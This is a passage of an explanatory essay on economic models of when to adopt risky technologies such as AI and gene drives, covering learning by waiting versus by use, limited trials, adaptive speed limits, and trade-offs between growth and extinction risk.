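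- At 2.6% growth, the new technology produces 1.27 units, a yearly gain of 0.27. The expected loss is 0.0818% × (50 + 182) ≈ 0.19, so the sector should switch.
- At 3.8% growth, the new technology produces 2.05 units, a yearly gain of 1.05. The expected loss is 0.0818% × (50 + 2,054) ≈ 1.72, so the sector should wait.

The faster technology offers almost four times the gain, but nine times the expected loss.

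The second reason holds only if the technology keeps improving while nobody uses it. In that case, a sector that switches a year late gets the same version as everyone else and loses only a year's output. If sales fund the next version, as they do for many commercial products, delay also slows improvement. The loss from waiting is then larger than the model assumes, much as it was in the earlier example where the technology itself caused the transformation.

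### How long adoption takes

Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates from a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, which expected AI and other automation to add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to yearly growth in the United States. They added 0.6 points to a 2% trend in one case and 1.8 points in the other. For the starting belief, they doubled the 10% median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to include lesser disasters.

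As long as no disaster occurs, the threshold formula gives the following path. The share of sectors is (L − 1) ÷ 4 because damages are spread evenly between 1 and 5.

| Year | Belief in a disaster | Threshold and share of sectors at 2.6% growth | Threshold and share of sectors at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | Below 1; none | 1.02; under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 1.13; 3% | 1.22; 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 2.16; 29% | 1.57; 14% |
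| 40 | 3.3% | 4.10; 78% | 2.21; 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | Above 5; all | 3.32; 58% |

The first users should switch to the faster technology around year 9 and to the slower one around year 18, because the faster one soon produces noticeably more than the old technology. The adoption curves cross just before year 22. After that, the slower technology spreads much more quickly, reaching every sector around year 43, while the faster one takes until year 59. "Slower adoption" therefore means that adoption finishes later, even though first use should come earlier.

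In both cases adoption speeds up over time. The expected damage is proportional to the estimated probability of a disaster, so each halving of that probability roughly doubles the damage worth risking. Once the probability is small, it halves about every fourteen years. But the acceleration depends on how sectors differ. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that when sectors differ in how much they benefit from the technology but not in its damages, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

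Adoption is easier to reverse in this example than with many hard-to-reverse technologies, since half of the sectors can go back after a disaster. If none could, the share at year 40 would fall from 78% to 32% for the slower technology and from 30% to 14% for the faster one.

A gene drive would not fit a sector-by-sector plan either, because it spreads by itself. The planner would have to choose one release date for the whole economy, based on the average damage of three times output. If the release could not be reversed, she should wait until around year 45 if growth is 2.6% and around year 59 if it is 3.8%. These dates only illustrate the mechanism, because nobody has measured the damages and a different range of damages would change every date.

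### Growth has to be close to the discount rate

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth lowers adoption only after a critical date. Before that date, the benefit of a larger quality gap outweighs the greater damage. The critical date comes sooner for faster-growing technologies. As growth approaches the discount rate, the share of sectors that should be using the technology at any given date falls to zero.

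At 2.6% growth, the critical date is about 250 years away, long after every sector has switched, so a slightly faster technology should spread sooner throughout the process. At 3% growth the critical date is about year 35, and at 3.8% it is about year 10.

The comparison between 2.6% and 3.8% hides this pattern, because adoption rises and then falls between the two.

| Growth of the new technology | Share of sectors at year 40 | Year when every sector has switched |
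|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 22% | 55 |
| 2.6% | 78% | 43 |
| 3.0% | 92% | 41 |
| 3.4% | 74% | 44 |
| 3.8% | 30% | 59 |
| 3.9% | 16% | 70 |
| 3.99% | 2% | 113 |

Up to about 3%, faster growth calls for faster adoption, because the technology becomes worth having sooner. Above 3%, faster growth calls for slower adoption, and the effect becomes extreme once growth is within a tenth of a percentage point of the 4% discount rate. Raising growth from 3.9% to 3.99% barely changes the technology, but it makes the present value of all future damages ten times as large.

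The result is therefore very sensitive to the discount rate. Raising the rate from 4% to 5%, with everything else unchanged, makes the faster technology finish first, reaching every sector around year 32 compared with year 36 for the slower one. Economists commonly disagree about discount rates by more than one percentage point, so the model gives weak guidance on ordinary differences in growth. Its case for slower adoption applies most to people who care a lot about the distant future, because they use a low discount rate, and even modest growth comes close to that rate.

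### Whether damages grow with capability

The assumption that damages are proportional to quality matters just as much. Acemoglu and Lensman tested an alternative in which each sector's yearly damage is a fixed amount, however good the technology becomes. Faster growth then always calls for faster adoption. Starting from the same damages as before, every sector should switch by about year 10 instead of year 59 at 3.8% growth, and by about year 21 instead of year 43 at 2.6%.

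They argue that proportional damages are the more natural assumption for AI. A system that writes better can also write more convincing disinformation, and one that programs better can help with more serious cyberattacks. The assumption is plausible for misuse, because attackers benefit from the same abilities as everyone else. It is less plausible when something outside the technology limits the harm. If a gene drive wiped out an insect that farmers rely on, the loss would depend on what the insect was worth, and later improvements in genetic engineering would not increase it.

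The result also requires damages to keep growing after the disaster. In the model, a stuck sector keeps receiving every improvement, so its damages grow forever at the same rate as the technology's quality. In practice, a school system that could not give up its chatbots might still refuse the next version. If every stuck sector could keep the version it had when the disaster struck, its damages would stay constant, and their present value would no longer depend on the technology's later growth. Faster growth would then speed up adoption at every date. By year 20, all sectors should be using the faster technology, compared with 9% for the slower one.

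The case for slowing down is therefore strongest when people can neither stop using the technology nor stop it getting better at doing harm. Publicly available attack tools may meet both conditions, because victims cannot control which version an attacker uses, but many products that firms sell to willing customers probably do not.

### When damages are smaller than output

The main result also requires large damages. In the calibration, every sector's damages are at least as large as its output from the new technology, so a sector stuck with the technology yields no net benefit. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the effect of growth reverses for sectors whose damages are smaller than their output, and these sectors should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

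This is because faster growth shortens the period in which being stuck with the new technology does any harm. Suppose that after a disaster, damages equal half of a sector's output. The new technology then produces a net 0.5 × Qₙ, so it beats the old one once its quality is more than twice as high. From then on, the planner would choose it even if she could go back. Starting from equal quality, reaching that point takes about 116 years at 2.6% growth but only 39 years at 3.8%.

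Some delay is still worthwhile for these sectors, because it lets the planner learn and avoids the temporary losses. But adoption no longer falls to zero as growth approaches the discount rate. If sectors' damages ranged from zero to five times output, the 20% of sectors with the smallest damages would follow this pattern, while adoption in the rest would still fall to zero.

A technology doesn't belong in this group just because its damages are probably small. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that any chance of large damages lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damages are small. A planner who expects mild harm should still wait longer if the harm could turn out to be much worse and she could not undo it.

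### Faster progress in everything else

So far the faster growth has come from the risky technology itself. But the central claim is about a transformation with any cause, and such a transformation may also improve the alternatives to the risky technology. The model represents this improvement through the growth rate of the old technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth in the old technology reduces use of the new one at every date, whether damages are large or small. It narrows the new technology's lead and gives sectors stuck with the new one more to lose. If the old technology grew at 2.4% instead of 2%, while the new one still grew at 2.6%, the share of sectors using the new one at year 40 would fall from 78% to 13%.

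A transformation might also speed up both technologies equally. If each grows 1.2 percentage points faster, the old one grows at 3.2% and the new one at 3.8%. The new technology's lead does not change, but the share at year 40 falls from 78% to 8%. In the threshold formula, adding a percentage point to both growth rates has the same effect as subtracting one from the discount rate. The planner gives more weight to the distant future because it has more output, so she is less willing to risk it for a small gain today.

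This result is the model's best support for the central claim. Unlike the effect of the new technology's own growth, this effect doesn't reverse at low growth rates. With large damages, once any sector has reason to use the new technology, faster growth in both technologies lowers the threshold. The result also matches the first premise of the informal argument and has the same weakness, because the safe alternative has to improve in the field where people are delaying the new technology.

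### Risk neutrality and a single planner

A risk-neutral planner values an extra unit of output equally in a poor world and a rich one, so she can add up gains and losses directly. Most people, though, would say that an extra unit matters less to someone with fifty times today's income.

Dropping the assumption of risk neutrality could strengthen or weaken the case for delay. People who dislike risk would give up more to avoid a disaster that took most of what they had, which favours delay. But if growth makes everyone rich, later gains and later damages both count for less, which weakens the two reasons for slowing down. In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, faster growth raises the effective discount rate once people are sufficiently averse to risk, the opposite of what happens in this model. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that risk aversion could strongly affect the answer and leave it to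 later work.

The planner also controls the whole economy, so nobody adopts the technology before she allows it. Without that control, firms would adopt it sooner because they bear only part of the damage. Foreign governments might also adopt it sooner. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, praised the paper for laying out which assumptions a case for slowing AI might need. The post then listed three considerations against slowing: selective early use may help people learn, a rival country may have worse safety procedures, and a central regulator may push development into forms that are harder to monitor.

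Rivals that adopt a technology are a serious problem for the result when its damages cross borders. In the model, only sectors that use the technology suffer damages, so a sector that waits is completely safe. But a country that delayed adopting a technology for spreading disinformation could still receive disinformation from abroad. It would then give up the output without avoiding the harm, and its best policy would depend on whether its delay persuaded other countries to wait.

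### Explosive growth

The model requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate. Otherwise its future output and damages both have infinite present value, and the planner cannot compare them. With trend growth of 2% and a discount rate of 4%, the technology must add less than 2 percentage points to growth. More than half of the McKinsey range that Acemoglu and Lensman cite is above that limit, and transformative growth would be far above it.

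Adoption falls to zero just below the limit because permanent growth makes any permanent loss enormous. Above the limit the formula no longer applies, so extending the table does not show that people should never adopt an explosively growing technology.

The model can accommodate faster growth if the discount rate is higher. If the new technology grew at 25% a year and the planner discounted at 30%, every sector should switch within about two years. The planner switches this quickly because she gives almost no weight to the future. At that discount rate, a harm twenty years away counts for only a quarter of 1% of its size.

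It makes more sense to assume that explosive growth is temporary. If the new technology grows at 25% a year for ten years and then at 2%, the old technology's rate, every total is finite again at a discount rate of 4%. The comparison between this year's gain and the expected loss still works if the planner adds up the future year by year.

At the start of such a burst, a permanent harm is worth about 440 times its current yearly amount, compared with 50 times if the technology grew at 2% throughout. This is a strong reason to wait, but the technology also becomes useful very quickly. The first sectors should switch after about a year, a quarter of all sectors by year 5, and the rest by about year 9, when the new technology produces nearly eight times as much as the old one. Such a burst would justify a delay of a few years, rather than the decades in the original example.

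This fits the informal argument that a near transformation makes a short wait worthwhile. At year 9, though, the planner still puts the chance of a future disaster at 14%, because she learns at the same rate per calendar year however fast the technology changes. She accepts that risk, rather than waiting for proof of safety, because the gains have become so large. If the transformation also sped up research into the harms, she could switch with more confidence. If it made the disaster likely to arrive sooner, she would learn more from each year without one, but each year would also be more dangerous.

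In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) avoids the problem of infinite values by modelling a short period directly. He counts the value of AI services over five years and reports the risk of catastrophe separately, so he needs no present value for an endless future. In his scenario, an unrestricted AI developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. The chance of catastrophe over those months is 75%, a figure he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

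Gan then considers a developer that spends its computing power on safety research first and afterwards repeats the full-speed path, using the growth in computing power to continue the safety work. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. Customers lose all the value they would have had in the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years.

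The benefit of delay in Gan's model comes from safety research, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's planner benefits just from waiting and observing. Waiting is also dangerous in Gan's model because existing systems carry an ongoing risk, so slowing down without doing more safety research would increase the total danger.

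## Models of learning by waiting and learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns by waiting, so she loses no information by holding the technology back. In Gans's main model, people learn about harms only by using the technology, so a planner who holds everything back learns nothing. According to the summary of his work in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, a pause then makes little sense unless people can learn some other way during it.

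### A warning that comes only with use

Gans's model has two periods, and in each a planner chooses what share of the economy uses the technology. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage of 3. Partial use reduces both in proportion. The planner starts with a probability μ that the technology is harmful and multiplies second-period results by a discount factor of 0.9.

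If the technology is harmful, the chance that she gets a warning before the second period equals the share of the economy that adopted it in the first. A harmless technology never triggers a warning, so full adoption always reveals whether the technology is harmful. If no warning comes, she lowers her estimate of the chance that it is harmful. For example, if she starts at 30% and half the economy adopts the technology without a warning, her estimate falls to about 18%.

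Take first the case where adoption is reversible. If everyone adopts at once, the expected total is

1 − 3μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ) = 1.9 − 3.9μ.

The first two terms give the first period's result, and the last term gives the second period's, when she continues only if the technology has proved harmless. The total is positive as long as μ is below about 49%. If she could not learn, she would adopt only when μ is below 33%. Between those two figures, she should adopt a technology that she expects to do net harm at first. At μ = 40%, for example, she expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second. Half adoption is worse because it makes a warning less likely. At μ = 40%, it is worth 0.08 in total, compared with 0.34 for full adoption.

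If adoption is irreversible, the share x that adopts in the first period is stuck with the technology in the second. Provided she would extend it to everyone if no warning came, the expected total is

x(1 − 3μ) + 0.9 × [1 − 3μ + 2μx(1 − x)].

The last term in the bracket is the value of learning. A warning arrives with probability μx and prevents a net loss of 2 on the share of the economy that has not yet adopted, 1 − x. The term is zero if nobody adopts, because no warning arrives, and also if everybody adopts, because a warning would come too late to prevent any loss.

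The best share is

x = ½ + (1 − 3μ) ÷ 3.6μ,

or everyone, where the formula gives more than 1. Full adoption is therefore best only up to a μ of about 21%. Above that she should adopt partially, with a share of 59% at μ = 30% and exactly half at 33%. At about 37% the best share is still 41%, but the expected total has fallen to zero, and beyond that point she should leave the technology alone. Gans's 2024 manuscript prints higher limits, which work out at about 90% for reversible adoption and 42% for partial adoption. They do not follow from its own payoffs: at μ = 50%, full reversible adoption already loses 0.05.

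The next table adds a planner who can learn by waiting. Her laboratory test will reveal the truth by the second period, regardless of what anyone adopts.

| Chance of harm (μ) | Reversible, learning by use | Irreversible, learning by use | Irreversible, learning by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts |
| 30% | Everyone adopts | 59% adopt | Wait for the test |
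| 35% | Everyone adopts | 46% adopt | Wait for the test |
| 45% | Everyone adopts | Nobody ever adopts | Wait for the test |
| 60% | Nobody ever adopts | Nobody ever adopts | Wait for the test |

When μ is 30%, waiting for the test is worth 0.63 and the best partial adoption is worth 0.28, so a good test is worth a lot when a choice is irreversible. Even a test that caught only half of harmful technologies would justify waiting if μ were between about 26% and 50%.

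In the version published in 2025, Gans concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption is reversible. The results are more mixed if adoption is irreversible. A planner who learns by use then adopts less than one who can never learn when μ is between 21% and 33%, and more when μ is between 33% and 37%.

Gans also points out that no single planner decides for the world. Each country can learn from those that adopt first, so each has a reason to let others take the risk, and the world as a whole may try the technology too little.

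### Faster progress when people learn by use

Gans's model has no growth, but it is easy to add. Suppose the technology improves so fast that its benefit and damage are both three times as large in the second period. Contrary to the central claim, if adoption is reversible, the limit for full adoption rises from 49% to 65%, because a warning now prevents a larger loss.

If adoption is irreversible, the highest μ at which everyone should adopt immediately falls from 21% to 12%, which supports the claim. At μ = 20%, the planner should cut first-period adoption from 100% to 69%. But as long as μ is under 33%, the best share in this example never falls below half, however fast the technology improves, because cutting adoption further would lose the warning that makes caution useful.

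A similar result holds for a single company. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. Faster technical progress makes AI more valuable to the firm, but also gives it more reason to delay a commitment it cannot undo. If the firm can learn enough from a pilot that does not cost too much, piloting is better than either deploying immediately or waiting passively. However, the firm in this model is waiting for a better product rather than for information about harm to other people.

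All of this assumes that warnings arrive in time. If even full adoption gave only a 50% chance of a warning before the second period, the reversible limit would fall from 49% to 40%. Fast progress makes late warnings more likely to matter. Suppose a harm takes two years to show. If use of the technology doubles every year, four times as many people will be using it by then. If use doubles every three months, 256 times as many will be. People would then be learning from use on a much smaller scale than the one they have to deal with. This is a reason to slow the technology's spread, even if they would learn nothing by stopping it altogether.

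### A full release or a limited trial

In Gans's model, a trial on 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of exposing a harm. That is hard on small trials. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that the first users reveal the most. The chance of learning from a trial with n users is

(n ÷ κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users at which learning is certain and α is below 1. If α is ½, a trial a quarter of that size already has a 50% chance of success.

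This changes the advice a good deal. With the same benefit of 1 and damage of 3, and a 60% chance of harm, Gans's planner would abandon the technology even if she could reverse it. But if a trial on a tenth of the population were certain to reveal whether the technology is harmful, it would have an expected loss of 0.1 × (0.6 × 3 − 1) = 0.08 and an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 from releasing the technology to everyone else if it proves safe. Guerreiro and colleagues find that some trial is worth running whenever full release looks too dangerous. They leave out the fixed costs of setting up a trial, which would rule out trials for the least promising technologies.

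They recommend a two-stage rule. If the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise she runs a trial with a capped number of users and, after seeing the results, approves the technology or orders its withdrawal. Because some effects appear only in the long run, she may still order withdrawal after a reassuring trial if too much uncertainty remains.

Economists usually prefer to tax a harm, so that the developer bears all of the damage and not only the part that falls on itself. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Suppose they disagree about a technology that has a benefit of 1 and could do damage of 3. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 40%, so she expects damage of 1.2, which exceeds the benefit. The developer puts it at 10%, expects to pay only 0.3 in tax, and releases.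 A tax based on the regulator's estimate of expected harm could stop that release, but the trial would still be the wrong size, because optimistic developers expect more from a trial and run larger ones. Correcting for this would require knowing what each developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are in order to pay less. A cap on the number of users avoids this problem, and it also works when a disaster would bankrupt the developer and leave it unable to pay the full bill.

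Such trials already exist. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator introduced "sandboxes", in which firms test new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since copied the idea.

For a release that nobody can undo, Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight. That leaves a single decision and a much cruder rule, which allows the technology if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and forbids it otherwise. This seems too simple, because it rules out learning by waiting and merges two kinds of irreversibility. In the first, the people in the trial are stuck with the technology but everyone else can still refuse it. The trial above would then lose another 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 2 ≈ 0.11, and would still be well worth running. In the second, the technology spreads beyond the trial by itself, which makes a trial pointless because a small release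 amounts to a full one.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

People learn about real technologies by waiting and by using them at the same time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back down. The firm and a regulator learn more as the scale grows and as time passes. These two sources of learning can interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a technology for years.

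The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it bears only part of the damage or because it keeps a disproportionate share of the gains. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what the firm wants.

They propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far she would scale the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information, and sets that as the ceiling. The firm can choose any scale up to the ceiling and pays nothing, but it can't go higher. Applied to Gans's irreversible example with a 30% chance of harm, the ceiling would be 59% in the first period. In the second, it would rise to 100% if no warning had come and stay at 59% if one had.

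Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy has the best worst case, meaning the result for society when the firm has whatever knowledge and motives would make that result worst. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology herself, since the firm might know nothing that she doesn't. The speed limit guarantees that much because a firm that stops short of it must either have learned something bad or want to keep its options open. If caution is worthwhile for a firm that likes gambling, it is worth even more to everyone else.

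The guarantee applies to the average result, given the regulator's beliefs. It may not hold if those beliefs are wrong, and it does not limit the damage in an unlucky case. It also assumes that the firm would otherwise move too fast. The developer of a malaria gene drive could easily move too slowly, because it might earn nothing from the lives it saved and fear blame for any accident. A ceiling would not correct this.

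The other result is that, among policies with the best worst case, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator never finds another way of continuing that is at least as good against every possible firm and better against some. Many policies fail this test. For example, if she promised to pay the firm for scaling all the way up to the ceiling, she would later want to cancel the payment, because it would discourage the firm from stopping when it privately learned bad news.

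This partly answers the worry that a delay will outlast its purpose, because the ceiling rises when the evidence improves and the regulator has no reason to regret raising it. But the regulator in the model wants only what is good for society, whereas a real agency may have staff and supporters who benefit from a low ceiling, or face a powerful industry asking for a higher one. Koh and Sanguanmoo found in their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that the limits of a sandbox should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change. Actual regulators may find this rule hard to follow when most of the evidence comes from the firm.

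### Buying time for defences

Delay can be useful even if nobody learns from it, as long as people use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a harmful technology become harmless at some rate, which may be lower when the technology is already in wide use. Speed limits remain the best policy in their model, but how high the limit should be depends on how quickly defences are developed.

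In the two-period example, adopting now at a 60% chance of harm loses an expected 0.8. Suppose that one period of work on defences would neutralise half of the harmful cases, though nobody could tell which. The chance of harm falls to 30%, and adopting in the second period is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09. The gain is small, but the defensive work has made the technology worth adopting. Gans notes that work on limiting harm is partly a substitute for learning, since a warning is worth less when the harm it would prevent is smaller.

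A recent attempt to gain time went less smoothly. In early April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its general-purpose model Mythos from the public because of concerns about its cybersecurity capabilities. Through Project Glasswing, it let about 50 partners use the model to search their own software for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Guerreiro and colleagues cite the project as a real example of the trial release in their model. The project also gave defenders a head start, but a short one, because a model of the same class was released to the public about two months after the announcement, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026).

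Defenders made little progress on repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings by November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. Some findings were duplicates or mistakes, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Some repairs may also have gone unrecorded. Even so, the bottleneck was clearly checking reports and writing fixes, and faster AI discovery added to the maintainers' queue. A longer delay would have helped only if someone had also paid for more of that work.

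People who call for pauses often want time to build defences as well as to learn. The 2023 open letter that prompted Gans's paper asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. Gans's objection that a pause teaches little does not apply to building defences. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not done significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. What people learned from building them is good evidence for learning by use. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence, since taking the risk may still have been a mistake even though it turned out well.

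### Pathogens and software

A laboratory could make a flu virus spread more easily in order to study vaccines against it. The first escape might be the disaster, and use gives no warning before the damage. A trial cannot stay small either, because the virus copies itself. Gans's argument for early adoption therefore does not apply in this case, and a limited release would not help.

Learning by waiting fits better, but not in the form that Acemoglu and Lensman give it, in which the planner grows more confident with each year that passes without a disaster. Twenty years without a release of the virus would not show what a release would do. People would learn only if someone did safer research in the meantime, for example on harmless relatives of the virus. Some of the most informative experiments would require making the dangerous version, which could escape. The case for delaying such a technology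 rests mostly on having time to build defences, and partly on what people can learn from the safer research.

An AI tutor in schools is close to the opposite case. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well for drugs, buildings and other physical products, which behave much the same after release as before. They work less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A test might show that an AI tool makes it easier to cheat in exams, but miss the students who lose interest over several years and the new ways of teaching that later make up for it. Delaying the tutor's release would reveal neither of these effects. If a company runs the tutor on its own computers, the company can change or withdraw it, so the reversible column of the table applies.

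The same program can belong to both cases. Its mistakes show up in ordinary use, but the help it gives someone planning an attack may become apparent only after the attack. Once a company lets people download a model, it cannot recall the copies. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary by Gans, recommends more small experiments while people can still limit the damage, and changes that make adoption easier to reverse. A software company can do both by offering access through its own servers before allowing downloads.

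Most technologies allow some learning before use and some during it. *Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models this as costly testing before introduction, followed by learning in use with the option to withdraw. Medicines roughly follow that path. Gene drives can also be tested before introduction, since researchers can study caged mosquitoes and release modified ones whose altered genes soon die out. But the first release of a self-spreading drive removes the option to withdraw. The decision to release one therefore has to rest on earlier tests, and if faster progress improves those tests, that is a reason to wait a little longer.

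## Models that weigh survival against growth and longer lives

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner adds up output and damages regardless of who receives them. When the possible damage is human extinction, the choice to wait can depend on whose welfare counts. A delay of a few decades is trivial if everyone who might ever live counts, but it matters much more if only people alive today count, because it is most of a lifetime for them.

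### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that humanity forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that each of the supercluster's roughly ten trillion stars could support ten billion people.

Bostrom concluded that this favors safety over speed, although it looks like an argument for going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Raising the chance of a billion-year future by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. By the same arithmetic, a thirty-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than three in a hundred million.

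On this view, the date of a transformation hardly matters. The loss from waiting five or even thirty years is negligible compared with the benefit of a tiny reduction in risk, so the only remaining question is whether the delay reduces the risk at all.

The argument requires that future lives count in full, however distant they are. Someone who discounts well-being at 3% a year would accept a delay of only about four months for the same percentage-point reduction in risk. The argument also requires that creating more happy people makes the world better. A person-affecting view counts only the well-being of people who exist now or will exist anyway, so extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. Bostrom estimated that loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive, and compared it in scale to poverty and disease.

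### Bringing all progress forward by a year

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what would happen if science, technology, institutions and moral norms all moved ahead by one year. He finds that the effect depends on what eventually ends humanity.

In a toy future of four years, the quality of life is 1, 2, 3 and then 4, for a total of 10. Advancing progress means skipping the first year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, people live through 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total rises to 14. If humanity ends because it invents something fatal after reaching level 4, the end also comes a year sooner. People then live through only 2, 3 and 4, and the total falls to 9, because they reach the better years earlier but gain no extra year to replace the one they skipped.

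Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. He treats the death of the sun and supervolcanoes as endings whose dates are fixed, and nuclear war and exhausted resources as endings that progress brings closer. Natural disasters are a weak reason to hurry, because the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, according to an estimate cited in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024).

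A uniform advance brings a dangerous technology and its defences forward together, so it doesn't help the defences arrive first. Holding back one technology while everything else continues is a different policy, and Ord's argument is compatible with it. He points out that if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some fields would be good, advancing the remaining fields must be even worse than advancing everything.

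### Growth against a yearly risk of extinction

To compare wealth with survival, we need to know how much wealth a life is worth. Jones builds this into a model in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a chance δ of killing everyone in each year that people use it. Society chooses how many years to run it, and afterwards keeps whatever standard of living it has reached. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

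g ÷ δ > v,

where g is the 10% growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

If the risk is 1% a year, the ratio on the left is 10, and people should start using the AI. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, and they should never start. Jones made up both risks for illustration, but they show that a difference of one percentage point can reverse the decision.

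As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. Eventually it reaches 10 and they should stop. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. At γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling, and with Jones's figures even infinite consumption would make life only one sixth better than an average American's today.

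| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use at a 1% yearly risk | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

The same reasoning implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone with very little consumption has a low v and much to gain from growth, so a gamble that is reasonable for them may be foolish for a rich person. But extinction would kill both, so they cannot each choose their own level of risk.

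### Longer lives and the tolerable risk

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-off risk at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. In some versions, the death rate also falls to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking.

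| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, longer lives matter far more than wealth, because extra consumption soon adds little to a life, while an extra year is worth about as much as any other. Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units", since both change people's chance of being alive.

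Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but his model is easy to extend to the choice in the central claim, between adopting a technology now and adopting it later. Suppose that γ = 2 and that 10% growth and longer lives would arrive without any risk after a wait. Having them immediately is then worth a one-off risk of up to 3.1% if the wait is five years and 14% if it is thirty, compared with 29% if no safe version ever comes. Without the longer lives, the limits are 0.9%, 3.4% and 4.9%. People are therefore much less willing to take the risk when the transformation is nearer, provided that it brings the same benefits safely.

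In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the future tolerates less risk if AI brings infinite consumption but not longer lives. With γ = 2, lowering the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points reduces the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%. Births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths mean a larger population in every later generation, and a more patient planner gives those generations more weight.

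Jones's 91% limit seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because he assumes that nothing except AI will ever lengthen lives. If the same benefits would arrive safely thirty years later, the tolerable risk would fall to about 14%. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He accepts that many people think extinction is worse, and that view would lower all of these limits.

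Safety research would be another reason to wait. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, and corrected a calculation error in August 2025. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### Passing through a dangerous period faster

In Jones's first model, people who stop using AI are safe from then on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the world is already dangerous, so halting technological progress still leaves some risk. They let the yearly risk of extinction depend on the level of technology and add it up over all future time. If the total is X, the chance of survival is e^(−X).

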